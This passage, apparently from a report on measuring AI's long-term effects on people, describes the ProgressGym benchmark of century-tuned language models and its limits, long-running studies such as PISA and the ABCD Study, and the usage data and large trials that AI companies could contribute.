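Historical texts may also let researchers study slow changes without waiting for them. For *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 38 gigabytes of books, laws, newspapers and other texts dating from 1221 to 2022. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 model further on each century's texts, producing 18 models that stand in for people of nine periods. Each model's answers to 5,104 questions yield 19 numbers that describe its moral rules, values and worldview. In the texts themselves, religion peaks in the 16th century, during the Reformation, and declines sharply after the 17th, which suggests that the collection captures some real history.

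ProgressGym tests methods of training AI. One task is to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and another is to predict how they will change. The third is the most relevant here because it includes a feedback loop. An AI learns from a model that simulates people of one century, and that model then learns from the AI's answers and the next century's texts. If the simulated people end up further behind the values of later centuries than real people were, the AI has slowed the change in their values. In this way, Qiu, who later led the work on the lock-in hypothesis, could compare a simulated loop between people and AI with a history without AI.

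However, the simulation moves forward one century at a time, so it has at most nine steps and can't represent a change that takes twenty years. Nearly all the texts are in English, and they come from people who could write and whose work survived. Llama 3 was trained on modern text before the additional training, so its 13th-century version may express ideas that nobody had in 1250. As with other simulated populations, the models' views may also vary less than those of real people.

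ProgressGym scores progress as movement toward the values of later centuries, which is its most debatable choice. If people's values had got worse in some respect, an AI that sped up the change would still score well. Researchers can use the simulation to find training methods that freeze values, but not to predict how fast real people's values will change or whether the changes will be improvements.

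### Studies under way and data that companies hold

Several long-running studies designed for other purposes could reveal effects of AI. PISA now takes place every four years instead of every three, according to K-12 Dive, so its next round is due in 2029. In May 2027 the OECD will publish the full results of a new PISA test of how well pupils solve problems with digital tools. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study enrolled nearly 12,000 American children aged nine and ten between 2016 and 2018 and tests them repeatedly as they grow up, so it has scores from before ChatGPT for people who were teenagers when it came out. In Britain, Understanding Society has interviewed members of the same households every year since 2009. Studies like these would be much more useful for measuring AI's effects if they included detailed questions about how people use AI and let researchers compare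 the answers with usage records.

AI companies alone hold many of the records needed to measure these long-term effects. They can see how an account's conversations change over several years, which version of a model each user had on a given day, and what happened when they gave different versions to different users. Outside researchers mostly work with smaller collections, such as the public chat logs in which Qiu and colleagues looked for changes after new model versions came out.

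Companies could also run the large trials. The encouragement trial in the second row of the table would need about 524,000 people, which is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A company could have its chatbot ask a random group of users for their own answer before giving one, and continue this for several years. But the company wouldn't know how those people did in exams or whether they argued differently at a council meeting. To find out, it would need their consent to link their accounts to tests run by independent researchers. The researchers would also need a guarantee that they could publish the results, since a company has little reason to publicize evidence that its product makes people worse at thinking.
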